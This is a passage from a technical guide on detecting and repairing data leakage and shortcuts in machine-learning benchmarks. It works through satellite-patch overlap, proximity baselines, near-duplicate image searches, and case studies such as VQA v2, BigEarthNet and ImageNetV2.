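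Five attribution methods nevertheless gave the watermarked area about twice the average importance for all three groups. The presence of a watermark in the test picture explained 45% to 67% of the variation in that importance. When the team compared the first two groups, whether the watermark had been linked to the class in training explained only 2% to 3%. A simple edge-detection filter, which does not use the network, produced images similar to those from the attribution methods.

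Some of the importance may be genuine, because networks trained without watermarks did slightly worse on pictures that had one. But a map cannot show whether a network has learned the shortcut if it looks much the same either way. This also weakens the evidence from the horse pictures, because a map might well have highlighted the copyright tag even if the classifier had not relied on it. The evidence on the COVID-19 detectors is stronger because the team followed the maps with swaps.

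### Newer methods that edit the input

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) defended explanations soon after Adebayo's study, arguing that some may detect shortcuts nobody suspects. More recent proposals change the input instead of only mapping the pixels. *Hide and Seek* (October 2026) hides meaningful parts of a picture, and was tested on models trained with an artificial shortcut at 11 strengths. As the models relied more on the shortcut, the importance of the real content fell, with correlations of 0.85 and 0.82 on two datasets. This shows that the method can detect declining use of real content, which is easier than naming an unknown cause.

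Hasić, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Which Modality Decides?*, look for edits to an image and its text that together change the prediction. They then restore the original image, the original text or both. If v is the log-odds of the original prediction, with the restored inputs in brackets, the contributions are:

image = v(image) − v(neither)

text = v(text) − v(neither)

interaction = v(both) − v(image) − v(text) + v(neither)

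Suppose the log-odds are 4 with the original image and text, 3 with only the original image, −1 with only the original text and −2 with neither. The image then contributes 5, the text 1 and the interaction 0, so the image decided the prediction. The method flags examples whose contributions are unusual for the model, and a reviewer can use the edits to see what to inspect.

The team planted a hospital marker in 6% of the chest X-rays. The method separated predictions that followed the marker from ordinary ones with an AUC of 1.000, although the test had at most ten examples of each. An older method, InterSHAP, matched this AUC but could not locate the marker. The overlap between the edited area and the marker was 0.84 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.15 for the best competing method.

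Hasić and colleagues acknowledge that common shortcuts may go unflagged, which is a serious limitation for auditing a benchmark. If sharpness determines the prediction at nearly every site, no site will look unusual.

### When the tests disagree

Benchmark builders and model users may reasonably rely on different tests. If file headers alone predict the label, the builder should repair the benchmark even if editing the headers changes no current model's predictions, because it might change a later model's. Someone choosing a model for a hospital needs to know how that particular model behaves, so the edit test matters more to them than whether headers alone predict the label.

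Editing the auxiliary input can show that a model relies on it even when that input alone predicts the labels poorly. On CVC-300, the caption explained at most 24% of the variation in polyp size (on a log scale) because 58 of the 60 captions contain the word "small", but MedCLIPSeg still relied on that word. Nataraj and colleagues therefore recommend combining three checks: editing captions at test time, predicting lesion size from captions alone, and training a model without text using the same recipe.

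Blanking the caption measures how much the published model depends on it, while retraining without captions measures how much they help a model trained this way. The two figures can be very different. Across the five colonoscopy sets, blanking the caption lowered the published model's score by 14.0 points, but models trained without captions scored only 3.4 points below models retrained with them.

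Attribution methods often disagree about the same input, as *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) notes for text classifiers. When an attribution map disagrees with the result of an edit, the edit is better evidence, provided that the edited input looks realistic and control edits of the same size have little effect on the prediction.

An edit that doesn't change the prediction is harder to interpret. The researcher may have edited the wrong property. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* found that sharpness and contrast gave away the label in COVIDx, a public collection of COVID-19 X-rays, and swapping letters would not have revealed that. A model may also be able to use either of two shortcuts. If an X-ray has both a letter and a border that give away the label, removing only one may leave the prediction unchanged, so the researcher should also remove both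 at once.

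## Testing for leakage between nearby places and near-identical images

Editing an auxiliary input shows whether a model relies on it, but not whether the input helps only because the test examples resemble the training examples. For example, if a training site lies 200 metres from a test site, a model can recognise the place from its satellite image and repeat the species it learned there. Copies of a photograph or scan in both the training and test sets cause a similar problem, even without location data. A benchmark builder can check for both problems by measuring how close each test example is to the training set, in kilometres or in image similarity.

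### How a satellite patch identifies its location

In BATIS, the bird benchmark that builds on SatBird, each satellite patch is a square 640 metres wide, centred on a birdwatching hotspot. Two patches of width w whose centres are Δx apart from west to east and Δy apart from south to north share this fraction of their area:

shared = (1 − Δx/w) × (1 − Δy/w), as long as both distances are below w

With centres 200 metres apart along one axis, the patches share 1 − 200/640 = 69% of their area.

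| Distance between centres | Shared area, along one axis | Shared area, along the diagonal |
|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 84% | 79% |
| 200 m | 69% | 61% |
| 400 m | 38% | 31% |
| 640 m | 0% | 9% |
| 905 m | 0% | 0% |

Patches can therefore overlap until their centres are w√2 apart, or 905 metres here. In *Habitat classification from satellite observations with sparse annotations*, Impiö, Härmä and colleagues (2022) used patches 490 metres wide and kept the points in their pretraining data at least 500 metres apart to avoid overlap, but two such patches on a diagonal can still share 8% of their area. They split their main data, 2,036 survey points in Finnish Lapland, more safely by drawing about 20% of the points at random for testing and removing every remaining patch that overlapped a test patch.

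Overlap helps a model because nearby sites tend to have the same species and habitats, a pattern called spatial autocorrelation that extends beyond the edge of the patch. Impiö and colleagues point out that a training patch and a test patch may lie near the same river, which a network could learn to recognise. They would have preferred to test in separate regions, but some of their 25 habitat types are very local, and the rarest had a single point.

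Some inputs derived from satellite images are little more than coordinates. For example, SatCLIP's location encoder learned from satellite images but takes only longitude and latitude as input. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Location Encoding Methods for Species Distribution Modelling* compared its output with simple transformations of the coordinates. Within the UK and within California, their similarity was 0.90 to 1.00, where 1 means identical up to rotation and scaling. Forbidding coordinates in a benchmark therefore does little to restrict entrants if they can still use such an embedding.

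### Measuring the distance to the training set

The basic check takes a few lines of code. It computes the distance from each test site to the nearest training site and reports the median distance and the share of test sites whose patches overlap a training patch. It then groups the test sites by distance and plots the score for each group.

A score that falls with distance from the training sites suggests that the model relies on neighbouring sites, but remote sites may also have unusual habitats, or fewer visits and so noisier labels. To separate these explanations, a builder can remove all training sites within, say, one kilometre of any test site, retrain the model and score the same test sites again. As a control, the builder should also retrain after removing the same number of training sites at random, because any model may do worse with less data.

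The usual alternative to a random split is a spatial hold-out, which reserves whole blocks or clusters of sites for testing. Small blocks offer little protection because much of their area is near an edge, where a patch may overlap one in the next block. In a square block 5 km wide, 45% of the area lies within 640 metres of the edge, compared with 2.5% in a block 100 km wide. Removing training sites from a buffer zone around each test block solves the problem at any block size.

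Field surveys often sample in clusters. *Forest tree species classification and entropy-derived uncertainty mapping using extreme gradient boosting* (Abdi and Wang, 2025) maps seven kinds of tree using data from Sweden's forest inventory, which groups its plots into tracts of 4 to 12. Within a tract in the study area, plots are 300 to 600 metres apart. If a random split reserved 20% of plots for testing, a test plot in a tract of four would have a 1 − 0.2³ = 99.2% chance of sharing its tract with at least one training plot. Abdi and Wang split the data by spatial blocks instead.

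### A baseline that knows only proximity

To measure how much a model could gain from the distances between test and training sites, the builder needs a baseline that uses nothing else. For presence and absence records, the baseline can rank test sites by their distance to the nearest training presence, closest first. For a benchmark of encounter rates such as SatBird, it can copy the rates from the nearest training hotspot.

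Suppose a test set has four presences, at 2, 5, 8 and 11 km from the nearest training presence, and ten absences. Four of the absences are at 1, 6, 7 and 12 km, and the other six are more than 100 km away. The baseline ranks the presence above the absence in 32 of the 40 possible pairs, so its AUC is 0.80. The distant absences account for 24 of those 32 pairs.

Distance-matched scoring removes this advantage by pairing each presence with the absence at the most similar distance from the training presences and ignoring the other absences. Here it keeps the absences at 1, 6, 7 and 12 km, and the baseline's AUC falls to 8/16 = 0.50. To do better, a model has to use information other than proximity.

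The November 2026 study of location encodings applied both kinds of scoring to 18 sets of inputs, including coordinates, climate data and satellite embeddings. Its global test covered 3,052 species and 525,010 map cells and used expert range maps as the correct answers. The table shows results for random forests and the proximity baseline.

| Input | Global AUC | Global, distance-matched | California AUC | California, distance-matched |
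|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proximity only | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Coordinates | 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.64 |
| SatCLIP | 0.98 | 0.65 | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| WorldClim climate data and elevation | 0.96 | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| AlphaEarth satellite embedding | not tested | not tested | 0.92 | 0.80 |

No input beat the proximity baseline on global AUC, because most cells are so far from any record of a species that distance alone rules them out. Worldwide, coordinates had a slightly higher AUC than climate data, but climate data were clearly better at separating presences from absences when the two were matched by distance. AlphaEarth's lead in California may partly come from the suspected leak through its training data.

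The California results come from a spatial hold-out with blocks of about 12,400 km², and the proximity baseline still reached 0.85. A species' range usually continues across the edge of a block, so presences in a test block are probably closer than absences to the training presences. The baseline is therefore still needed when a benchmark uses a spatial hold-out.

The right score depends on the purpose. Easy absences matter for a world map, which should show that polar bears don't live in Africa. A conservation agency choosing between two valleys near known populations should use the distance-matched score.

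### The dispute over spatial hold-outs

Researchers disagree about spatial hold-outs. Rolf (2023), in *Evaluation challenges for geospatial ML*, contrasts Meyer and colleagues (2019), who called spatial cross-validation "essential in preventing overoptimistic model performance", with Wadoux and colleagues (2021), who wrote that such methods "should not be used for assessing map accuracy".

A series of studies cast doubt on published accuracy figures. One of the best known, by Ploton and colleagues in 2020, used a buffered test on maps of forest biomass. They held out a point, removed all training points within a certain radius, predicted the held-out value, and repeated this with larger radii. If accuracy falls sharply as the radius grows, the model was relying on neighbouring points.

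Wadoux and colleagues start from a different quantity, a map's average accuracy over every place on it. A survey can estimate this average much as an opinion poll estimates a vote. The test sites must come from a probability sample, in which every place has a known, nonzero chance of selection, and must be chosen independently of how the model was trained. If the survey visits one in 100 lowland cells and one in 1,000 mountain cells, each sampled mountain cell counts ten times as much in the average as a lowland cell. The estimate is then valid for any model, even if the training sites are clustered. A spatial hold-out does not estimate this average, because it tests the model at places farther from its training data than most of the map is.

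An invented example shows how a random split can be too optimistic and a hold-out too pessimistic for the same map. The last three columns give the share of places at each distance.

| Distance to nearest training site | Accuracy | Random split | The whole map | Large blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 km | 95% | 80% | 10% | 0% |
| 1 to 10 km | 85% | 14% | 60% | 10% |
| Over 10 km | 70% | 6% | 30% | 90% |
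| Average accuracy | | 92.1% | 81.5% | 71.5% |

The random split overstates the map's accuracy by 10.6 points, and the blocks understate it by 10.

Defenders of spatial hold-outs have two good replies. First, probability samples are rare. Most datasets combine whatever records are available, so a random fifth of one represents the places where people collected data rather than the whole mapped area. Second, many users want to apply a model to a region with no training data, and accuracy in the sampled region doesn't measure how well the model will do there.

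Rolf argues that both positions can be correct because they concern different uses. She also describes a compromise by Milà and colleagues, who choose test splits so that the distances from test sites to training sites match the distances from mapped places to training sites. In the example, 10%, 60% and 30% of the test sites would fall in the three distance groups, and measured accuracy would be 81.5% if accuracy depended only on distance. A standard block size can't replace this calculation, since Rolf's earlier work found that the distance over which a model can extrapolate varies substantially with what it predicts.

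In SAGE, the global plant benchmark, Arens and colleagues kept training records that fall inside the test cells. They reason that the volunteer records and the vegetation plots come from independent sources with very different distributions, and that all models get the same treatment. Keeping these records is reasonable when the goal is to fill gaps in a map. But equal treatment does not guarantee a fair ranking, because a model that is better at recognising individual places would gain more from a training record in the same square kilometre. A proximity baseline would show how large that gain could be.

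### Checking a stated split against the code

A paper's description of its split can be ambiguous. For an earlier version of SatBird, Teng and colleagues grouped neighbouring hotspots into clusters and assigned whole clusters to the training, validation or test set. Villeneuve and colleagues write that BATIS follows SatBird, clusters hotspots within 5 km of each other, and ensures that "individual members of each cluster were proportionally distributed across splits". Taken literally, this would put neighbours on both sides of the split. But the stated aim of the BATIS split was to prevent autocorrelation, so the sentence may just be a loose description of the method Teng and colleagues used. Only the code and the released split files can show how BATIS was actually split.

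The published counts are another reason to look at those files. The hotspots in the three sets add up to the stated totals for Kenya and South Africa, but not for the United States. The United States sets add up to 49,342 in winter, compared with a stated total of 45,882, and 103,489 in summer, compared with 98,443. Some hotspots may appear in two sets, or the counts may come from different versions of the data.

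A reviewer can check the split in four steps:

1. Join the list of hotspot identifiers in each set to the coordinates, and check that no identifier or pair of coordinates appears in two sets.
2. Find the clustering call in the code and check its units. BATIS uses DBSCAN, an algorithm that links points within a chosen radius and follows the links to form clusters. A common implementation expects radians for distances on a globe, so 5 km is 5/6,371 = 0.00078. Someone who enters 5 with coordinates in degrees, and uses ordinary straight-line distance, gets a radius of more than 500 km along a meridian.
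3. Run the clustering again and count the clusters that have members in more than one set.
4. Compute the shortest distance between any test hotspot and any training hotspot.

The shortest distance between a test hotspot and a training hotspot is often enough to check the split. If the code links every pair of hotspots within 5 km and assigns whole clusters, no test hotspot can be closer than 5 km to a training hotspot, and the 640-metre patches cannot overlap. A shortest distance of 150 metres would show that the code did not split the data this way. Depending on its settings, DBSCAN can leave isolated points out of clusters, so the reviewer should check how the code assigns those points.

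### Searching for near-identical images

Most photographs and scans have no coordinates, so builders have to compare the images themselves. A checksum, a short code calculated from the exact data, finds only exact copies, because changing a single pixel changes the code. Comparing every training image with every test image is slow, since a collection with 280,741 training images and 60,697 test images has 17 billion such pairs.

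Perceptual hashing gives similar images the same or nearly the same code. *Data Leakage Detection and De-duplication in Large Scale Geospatial Image Datasets* (Adimoolam, Poullis and Averkiou, 2023) uses a version that shrinks each image and expresses it as a sum of wave patterns. This version keeps the 64 coarsest patterns and writes a 1 for each pattern whose strength is above the average of the 64 and a 0 for each of the others. The number of digits in which two codes differ, called the Hamming distance, measures how different the images are. The paper counts only identical codes as matches, which a computer can look up without comparing every pair.

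Changes in brightness and contrast barely affect the code, but rotating or mirroring the image does, so the builder also has to hash rotated and mirrored versions. A square image has eight such versions, counting the original. Adimoolam and colleagues used six of them and tested the method on 10,000 images with 5,000 planted copies. It missed two copies and raised no false alarms, while a simpler hash missed 218 and raised 664. All the planted copies were exact, rotated or mirrored, so the test does not show how well the method finds cropped ones. Shifting an image changes its code, so the method would probably miss most satellite patches that overlap by 69%, and comparing coordinates is a better way to find those.

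A person also needs to check the matches, because in two other collections of aerial and satellite images, nearly all the apparent copies were either pictures of water and grassland with little detail or blank areas without data.

Nearest-neighbour search can find looser resemblances. An image network turns each picture into a list of numbers, and the search finds the training image with the most similar list. Ramos, Ramos and Garcia (2025), in *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets*, called two images identical if their similarity was at least 0.98 and near-identical if it was between 0.95 and 0.98. In ImageNet's validation set, 1.6% of the images were identical to a training image and 1.8% were near-identical. The leakage rates they report are probably too low, because they chose these limits to avoid false alarms. In a test with known copies, the lower limit found every unaltered copy but only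 16% of those that had been cropped, rotated, recoloured or otherwise altered.

Copies do not always raise the score. Of the 789 validation images with an identical training image, 778 had a different label in the training set. A standard network classified 29% of those 778 correctly, compared with 83% of a random set of 789 validation images. The network had apparently memorised the training labels.

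More often, models do better on images that have copies in their training data. Ramos and colleagues also tested OpenCLIP, a model that learned from captioned web images, on ImageNet. It correctly classified 67.7% of the images that had near-identical copies in its training data, but only 54.8% of a random set of the same size. Comparison with the random set makes luck an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't show that the copies caused the difference, because pictures that many websites reproduce may be easier to recognise.

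### Building maps in the AICrowd benchmark

The AICrowd Mapping Challenge is a popular benchmark for outlining buildings in satellite images. Adimoolam and colleagues found that 56,608 of its 60,697 test images, or 93.3%, were also in the training set. Removing copies within the training set, including rotated and mirrored ones, reduced it from 280,741 images to 29,338. Removing those that matched validation images left only 15,392. The benchmark's images come from SpaceNet 2, which has almost no duplicates, so the copies probably arose when someone prepared the new benchmark.

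Two published models, PolyWorld and HiSup, reproduced mistakes in the outlines. Where the annotation left out a building, the models sometimes left it out too. This is a warning sign of leakage, as is a score higher than label errors should allow.

Adimoolam and colleagues measured the effect by scoring HiSup separately on test images with and without an exact copy in the training set. They used average precision (AP), which runs from 0 to 100 and rewards a model for finding buildings and matching their outlines. HiSup scored 79.7 on the images with a copy and 65.4 on those without. Its overall score was 79.4 because nearly all the test images had a copy.

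Memorisation may not explain the whole difference of 14.3 points. The 4,089 unseen images could show denser towns or smaller buildings, for instance. A model trained without the copies would help to check this. If it also did worse on the unseen images, they would be harder regardless of memorisation.

### Unlinked images as a control

In *Does the Quantum Layer Help?* (October 2026), Duong, Maswita and colleagues used a stronger design after a simpler one had misled them. They examined the second version of the Nickparvar collection of brain scans, in which the file headers are almost enough to tell which scans show a tumour. The curator had announced that this version contained no duplicates.

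Their first search for near-duplicates linked 757 of the 1,600 test images to the training set. Including mirrored and rotated versions raised the number to 1,269, or 79%. They also matched the tumour images to one of the original collections, which lists patients. Of the 917 test images from that collection, 915 showed a patient who also appeared in the training set. A search for duplicates can miss different slices of one patient's brain, so a benchmark builder who has patient identifiers should always use them.

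Duong and colleagues first estimated that leakage raised accuracy by less than half a percentage point, by comparing test images that had copies in the training set with test images that seemed to have none. That estimate was wrong, partly because the search had missed most of the copies and partly because the two groups came from different sources. After a better search, only 87 test images had no link to the training set, and 74 of these were tumours from a source that the training images of that tumour type did not include. Networks classified only 30% to 37% of the 87 correctly, but this low accuracy mostly reflects the unfamiliar source and is weak evidence about the effect of leakage.

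The new design used the same images and changed only the split. The team trained each model once with the original split, which kept together only the copies found in the first search, and once with a stricter split, which also kept together the newly found copies and each patient's images. They then compared each image's predictions under the two splits. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the models lost under the stricter split, and negative values are gains. "Fixed features" refers to small classifiers trained on the output of an unchanged, pretrained network.

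| Link to the training data under the original split | Loss, fine-tuned networks | Loss, fixed features |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of the image | 3.7 to 4.0 | 3.9 to 9.6 |
| Only another image of the same patient | 3.5 to 4.6 | 2.3 to 6.9 |
| No link (750 images) | −1.7 to 1.2 | −5.5 to 3.5 |

The 750 unlinked images are the negative control. If the stricter split had simply produced worse models, accuracy should have fallen on these images too. For the fine-tuned networks, none of the changes could be distinguished from zero. For the fixed features, individual changes varied widely, but accuracy rose by 0.4 points on average. The losses on the linked images were therefore mostly due to the missing copies and patients. Some links may remain, because the team could not identify the patients in images from the other sources.

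The leakage also affected the study's main comparison, which tested whether a small simulated quantum circuit improves a network. With fixed features, the circuit was 4.4 points less accurate than an ordinary layer of the same width under the original split and 6.0 points less accurate under the stricter one, so the copies had hidden part of the circuit's disadvantage.

The stricter, patient-based split did not remove the artefact in the files. A classifier given only image size, aspect ratio and colour mode distinguished scans with tumours from those without with 91.8% accuracy on the official split and 93.0% on the patient-based one. Always answering "tumour" would score about 75%.

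## Rebuilding the benchmark and re-scoring the models

A repair often fixes one fault and leaves another, as the patient-based split of the brain scans did. A team has to choose a repair that fits the fault, check the result, and find out which published scores still hold.

### Choosing a repair

The best way to repair a leaking auxiliary input is usually to regenerate it for every example, using a rule that depends on neither the label nor the split. In the constructed example of 1,000 sites, the team could download all the images again from the coarse archive. Blurring the 230 sharp images would take less work but would be riskier, because software blur may leave different traces than a coarse sensor does. The rule also has to cover the training set, because models trained on the old images would still learn the artefact.

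Removing the input is quicker, and it is the right choice when no real user would have that input, such as a record number. But it also removes any legitimate information the input contains, such as the reed beds in a satellite image. Removal can also fail because another input also gives away the labels, as the text did in Verma's fake-news dataset.

If the classes came from different sources, the team can save every image with the same dimensions, file type and compression. This takes little work, but earlier processing may leave traces, as in the KAU-BCMD mammograms.

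Splitting the data again repairs a benchmark whose training set contains neighbours or copies of test examples, or data from the same patients. This needs no new data, but it can't remove an artefact that is in both sets.

Rebalancing means dropping or adding examples until the auxiliary input no longer predicts the label. Dropping them can be expensive. Suppose the team with the 1,000 sites wants sharp images to be equally common among presences and absences, and also wants to keep the share of presences at 20%. It has only 10 blurred presences and 40 sharp absences, so the largest possible set is:

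| | Sharp image | Blurred image | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Species present | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Species absent | 40 | 40 | 80 |

The team would lose 900 of its 1,000 sites, and the standard error of the AUC at chance would rise from 0.023 to 0.073.

Building a new test set takes the most work, and it helps against an artefact only if the team collects the data differently from the original. Retiring the benchmark makes sense when repairing it would take more work than replacing it, or when so many models have been trained on the answers that repairing the files would not help.

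### The order of work

1. Fix the data with a script that rebuilds the benchmark from the raw files. If there are several faults, fix them one at a time and keep each intermediate version, because otherwise nobody can tell later which change moved the scores.
2. Repeat every detection test, including those that the old version passed. A repair can introduce a new leak, for example if the new download fails more often for absences. These checks are cheap, so they should come before any retraining.
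3. Retrain the old models on the repaired training set, with their original code and settings and several random seeds. Retrain the partial-input baselines too.
4. Publish the old and new scores side by side. For each model, give the old score, the score of the old weights on the repaired test set, and the score after retraining.
5. Give the repaired data a new version number, list every example that changed, and keep the old release available so that others can check the comparison.

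### Why re-scoring the old weights is not enough

Running published models on the repaired test set takes hours, while retraining them takes weeks. The new scores show how well those particular models work without the artefact, which is useful to someone who already uses one, but they don't show how good the method is, because a model that learned the artefact in training may have learned little else.

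Suppose network A learned from the old data to predict presence from sharp images and scored an AUC of 0.95. Network B was too crude to detect blur, so it learned some habitat instead and scored 0.75. When every site has a sharp image, A's old weights score 0.50 and B's still score 0.75, so B appears to be better. After retraining on the repaired images, A also learns habitat and reaches 0.80. A is therefore the better architecture for a new project, but only the retrained scores are a fair basis for choosing it, because its original lead came from detecting blur.

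In *Making the V in VQA Matter*, Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016) measured all these scores when they repaired VQA, a dataset of questions about photographs. People had written the questions while looking at the pictures, so they tended to ask about a clock tower only if there was one. Answering "yes" to every question that began "Do you see a" scored 87%.

The team had to balance the answers to each question, because equal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers overall would still have let a model guess from the wording. The answer to questions starting "Is there a clock" was "yes" 98% of the time, and the answer to those starting "Is the man standing" was "no" 69% of the time. A worker saw a question, its answer and 24 pictures similar to the original, and chose one for which the question still made sense but the answer was different. Ten other workers then answered the question for the new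 picture. A model that ignores the picture gives the same answer both times, so it will be wrong at least once.

The table gives accuracy in per cent. The full balanced training set is about twice as large as the old one, so the team also trained on a balanced set about the size of the old one. "Question and picture" is a network similar to the question-only one that also takes the picture as input. HieCoAtt and MCB are stronger models, and MCB won the 2016 VQA competition.

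| Training and test data | Question only | Question and picture | HieCoAtt | MCB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old training, old test | 48.21 | 54.40 | 57.09 | 60.36 |
| Old training, balanced test | 41.40 | 47.56 | 50.31 | 54.22 |
| Balanced training of similar size, balanced test | 41.47 | 49.23 | 51.88 | 56.08 |
| Full balanced training, balanced test | 43.01 | 51.62 | 54.57 | 59.14 |

MCB's old weights lost 6.1 points on the balanced test. Retraining on the same amount of data recovered 1.9 of them, and the extra data added another 3.1. Comparing only the first row with the last would have shown a loss of 1.2 points and hidden most of the effect of the repair.

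The first two columns of scores show how much the picture adds. It added 6.2 points on the old test, and still 6.2 when the team ran the old weights on the balanced test. After retraining on the same amount of data, the picture added 7.8 points. Re-scoring without retraining would therefore have suggested that the repair did not make the picture more useful.

Retraining helped most on questions whose wording had given away the most about the answer. On yes-or-no questions, MCB's accuracy fell from 81.2% to 70.4% when the model was tested on the rebuilt benchmark with its old weights, and recovered to 74.9% after retraining on the same amount of balanced data. The same retraining brought no gain on questions whose answers were neither yes or no nor a number. HieCoAtt gave the same answer for both pictures of a pair in 59.9% of cases before it was trained on balanced data and in 49.4% afterward.

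The repair was incomplete. For 22% of the questions, workers found no suitable picture among the 24, for instance when they needed a banana that was not yellow. In about 9% of cases, the most common answer for the new picture was the same as for the old one. The question-only model still scored 43.0% after full retraining, compared with 24.0% for always giving the most common answer.

### Changing the split: retinal scans

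In *Inflation of test accuracy due to data leakage in deep learning-based classification*, Tampu, Eklund and Haj-Hosseini (2022) examined a collection of retinal scans downloaded over 14,500 times. Each scan is a stack of thin slices, and neighbouring slices look almost the same. In version 2 of the collection, 92% of the test images came from patients who were also in the training set, while version 3 had no such overlap.

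They trained the same small network, LightOCT, on each version's official split. They also made their own splits of both versions, some that assigned each image separately and some that kept each patient's images together. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| | Official split | Random split by image | Split by patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 2 | 91.1 | 77.0 | 66.9 |
| Version 3 | 70.4 | 73.8 | 67.1 |

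The official scores differ by 20.7 points, but this difference does not isolate the effect of the overlap, because the training and test images both changed between versions. The last column shows that the two versions are about equally hard when no patient is in both the training and test sets, so most of the drop probably comes from the overlap. The official test sets have only about 1,000 images each, so one may still be somewhat easier than the other.

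In version 2, splitting by image instead of by patient raised accuracy by 10.1 points. Accuracy was another 14.1 points higher on the official split. Tampu and colleagues attribute this further increase to nearly identical images in the training and test sets, in addition to the overlap in patients.

The 70.4% figure is also unsettled. An earlier study reported about 96% on version 3 with the same architecture, loss function and optimiser, but Tampu and colleagues could not reproduce that result.

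Two studies also mixed versions, training on version 2 and testing on version 3, and reported accuracies of 99.6% and 99.8%. The curators had separated version 3's test patients from version 3's training patients, but version 2's training set may include some of those test patients. Papers should therefore state which version they used for training and which for testing.

### Several repairs at once: BigEarthNet

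BigEarthNet is a benchmark for recognising land cover in satellite images from ten European countries. Clasen, Hackel and colleagues (2024), in *reBEN*, rebuilt it from the original 125 satellite tiles and changed almost every stage:

- They processed the optical images with version 2.11 of the software that corrects for the atmosphere, in place of version 2.5.5.
- They dropped 6 tiles that failed quality checks.
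- They took the labels from an updated land-cover map, which corrected wrong and missing labels.
- They removed patches with labels for less than 75% of their pixels.
- They replaced a split in which training and test patches lay close together.

This left 549,488 pairs of radar and optical images. The new split divides each square tile into an outer frame for training, an inner frame for validation and a central square for testing. The frames cover half and a quarter of the tile, and the square covers the remaining quarter. If the tile is s wide, the central square must be s√0.25 = 0.5s wide, and the square that holds it and the inner frame must be s√0.5 = 0.707s wide. The inner frame is therefore (0.707 − 0.5)/2 = 0.104 of the tile's width. A tile is about 110 km wide, so roughly 11 km separate the training patches from the test patches. (The paper's formulas give the two frames each other's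 widths. Anyone who copied them would put only 37% of the tile in the training set.)

Neighbouring tiles overlap at their edges. The outer frames are in the training set, so overlapping patches from the same season end up there together. Validation patches still border training patches, so validation scores may be too high, even though test scores are better protected.

Clasen and colleagues trained eight networks on the new data, three times each, but did not report scores on the old version, so their results don't show how much the old split inflated scores or whether the old ranking of models holds. Running old weights on the new images would not answer these questions, because they warn that the change in image processing alone may lower the scores of models trained on the old images. A better comparison would apply the new split to the old images and labels, which is possible because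 the patches cover the same places. Any change in scores would then come from the split and the few patches that the new version drops.

### A new test set: the dispute over ImageNetV2

Researchers had tested models on ImageNet's validation images for years, and many suspected that models had become tuned to them. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues followed the original procedure to collect 10,000 new images from the same photo site and a similar period. Every model was less accurate on the new images, usually by 11 to 14 percentage points. The best model's accuracy fell from 82.9% to 72.2%.

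The order of the models hardly changed, and the scores followed a line:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

Since the slope is above 1, each point gained on the old images corresponded to slightly more than a point on the new ones. If later models had scored higher because of tuning on the old images, the slope should have been below 1. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder and that the models performed poorly on them. They acknowledged that tuning could still have contributed about the same amount to every model's drop in accuracy.

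The team had tried to match the difficulty of the old images. At least ten online workers saw each image in a grid and selected the pictures that showed a given class, such as goldfish. An image's selection frequency is the share of workers who selected it. The team chose new images whose selection frequencies matched those of the old ones, and also built two test sets with more easily recognised images.

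| How the team chose the images | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Matched to the old images | 0.73 | −11.8 |
| At least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 |
| The ten highest in each class | 0.93 | +2.1 |

All three sets contain correctly labelled images from the same pool, yet average accuracy differs by about 14 points between them. Scores on a new test set are therefore hard to compare with scores on an old one unless both sets use the same selection rule.

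Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found that the matching itself had made the new images harder. They illustrate the error with two piles of coins, one of rigged coins that always land heads and one of fair coins. Someone flips every coin ten times and keeps the fair coins that landed heads each time. Those coins have the same record as the rigged ones, but in the next ten flips they will average five heads.

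The unfiltered pool of new photographs contained many poor examples, and some looked good because ten workers happened to select them. In the team's simplest model, the share of the new test set with the intended difficulty is

n / (n + α + β)

where n is the number of workers per image, and α and β describe how selection frequencies vary in the pool. The rest of the set is no better than the unfiltered pool. With α = β = 2, the intended share is 10/14 = 71% with ten workers and 40/44 = 91% with forty.

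The team then had 40 workers judge each image. The old images had an average selection frequency of 85.2% and the new ones 80.7%, although the new ones had scored slightly higher in the original measurements. Weighting the new images to match the old ones on these better measurements reduced the accuracy drop from 11.7 points to 5.7. Two methods of correcting for the remaining noise reduced it further, to 4.6 points and 3.6 ± 1.5 points.

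The correction depends on a statistical model of the workers' choices, but other evidence supports it. When Engstrom and colleagues repeated the matching with the original data and only five workers per image, the accuracy drop grew from 12 to 14 points, as their explanation predicts. The remaining 3.6 points could come from tuning on the old images or from another difference between the sets, and the analysis cannot separate the two. The analysis does not undermine the finding that the models kept their ranking.

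Builders who filter on any noisy estimate face the same problem. For example, a team might match absences to presences by survey effort, which it estimates from a handful of checklists per site. It can detect the error by matching with only some of the checklists, then using the rest to compare effort between the matched presences and absences.

### How a filter can favour some models

Filtering questions based on a model's answers can also change the ranking. Suppose models A and B each answer 700 of 1,000 questions correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. A builder decides that the benchmark is too easy and deletes 350 questions that A got right. A now scores 350/650 = 54%, while B still scores about 70%. B leads by 16 points even though the two models are equally good. The same can happen when a builder removes questions that a blind model can answer, if that model or a closely related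 one is also on the leaderboard.

VQA v2 may have a mild form of this fault. Goyal and colleagues found the 24 similar pictures with VGGNet, an image network, so VGGNet represents the two pictures in each pair similarly. HieCoAtt and the simpler question-and-picture model also process images with VGGNet, whereas MCB uses a different network. With their old weights, the first two models each scored 6.8 points lower on the balanced test, and MCB scored 6.1 points lower. The difference is in the expected direction but small, and MCB differs from the others in more than its image network. Goyal and colleagues did not test for the effect, which they could have done by choosing some of the pairs with another network and comparing the drops in score.

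The safest filter is a rule that doesn't use a model, such as one based on file size or distance. If a model is necessary, the builder should exclude that model and related models from the ranking, and compare the result with that of removing the same number of examples at random.

### What a correction notice should contain

Many repairs come with only a short notice. In *Datasheet for SatBird*, Teng, Elmustafa and colleagues promised to announce updates on the code-sharing site GitHub. On 8 April 2024, they announced there, in two sentences, that they had fixed some of the Kenyan satellite images and that the dataset now had 9,763 locations, all among the original 9,975.

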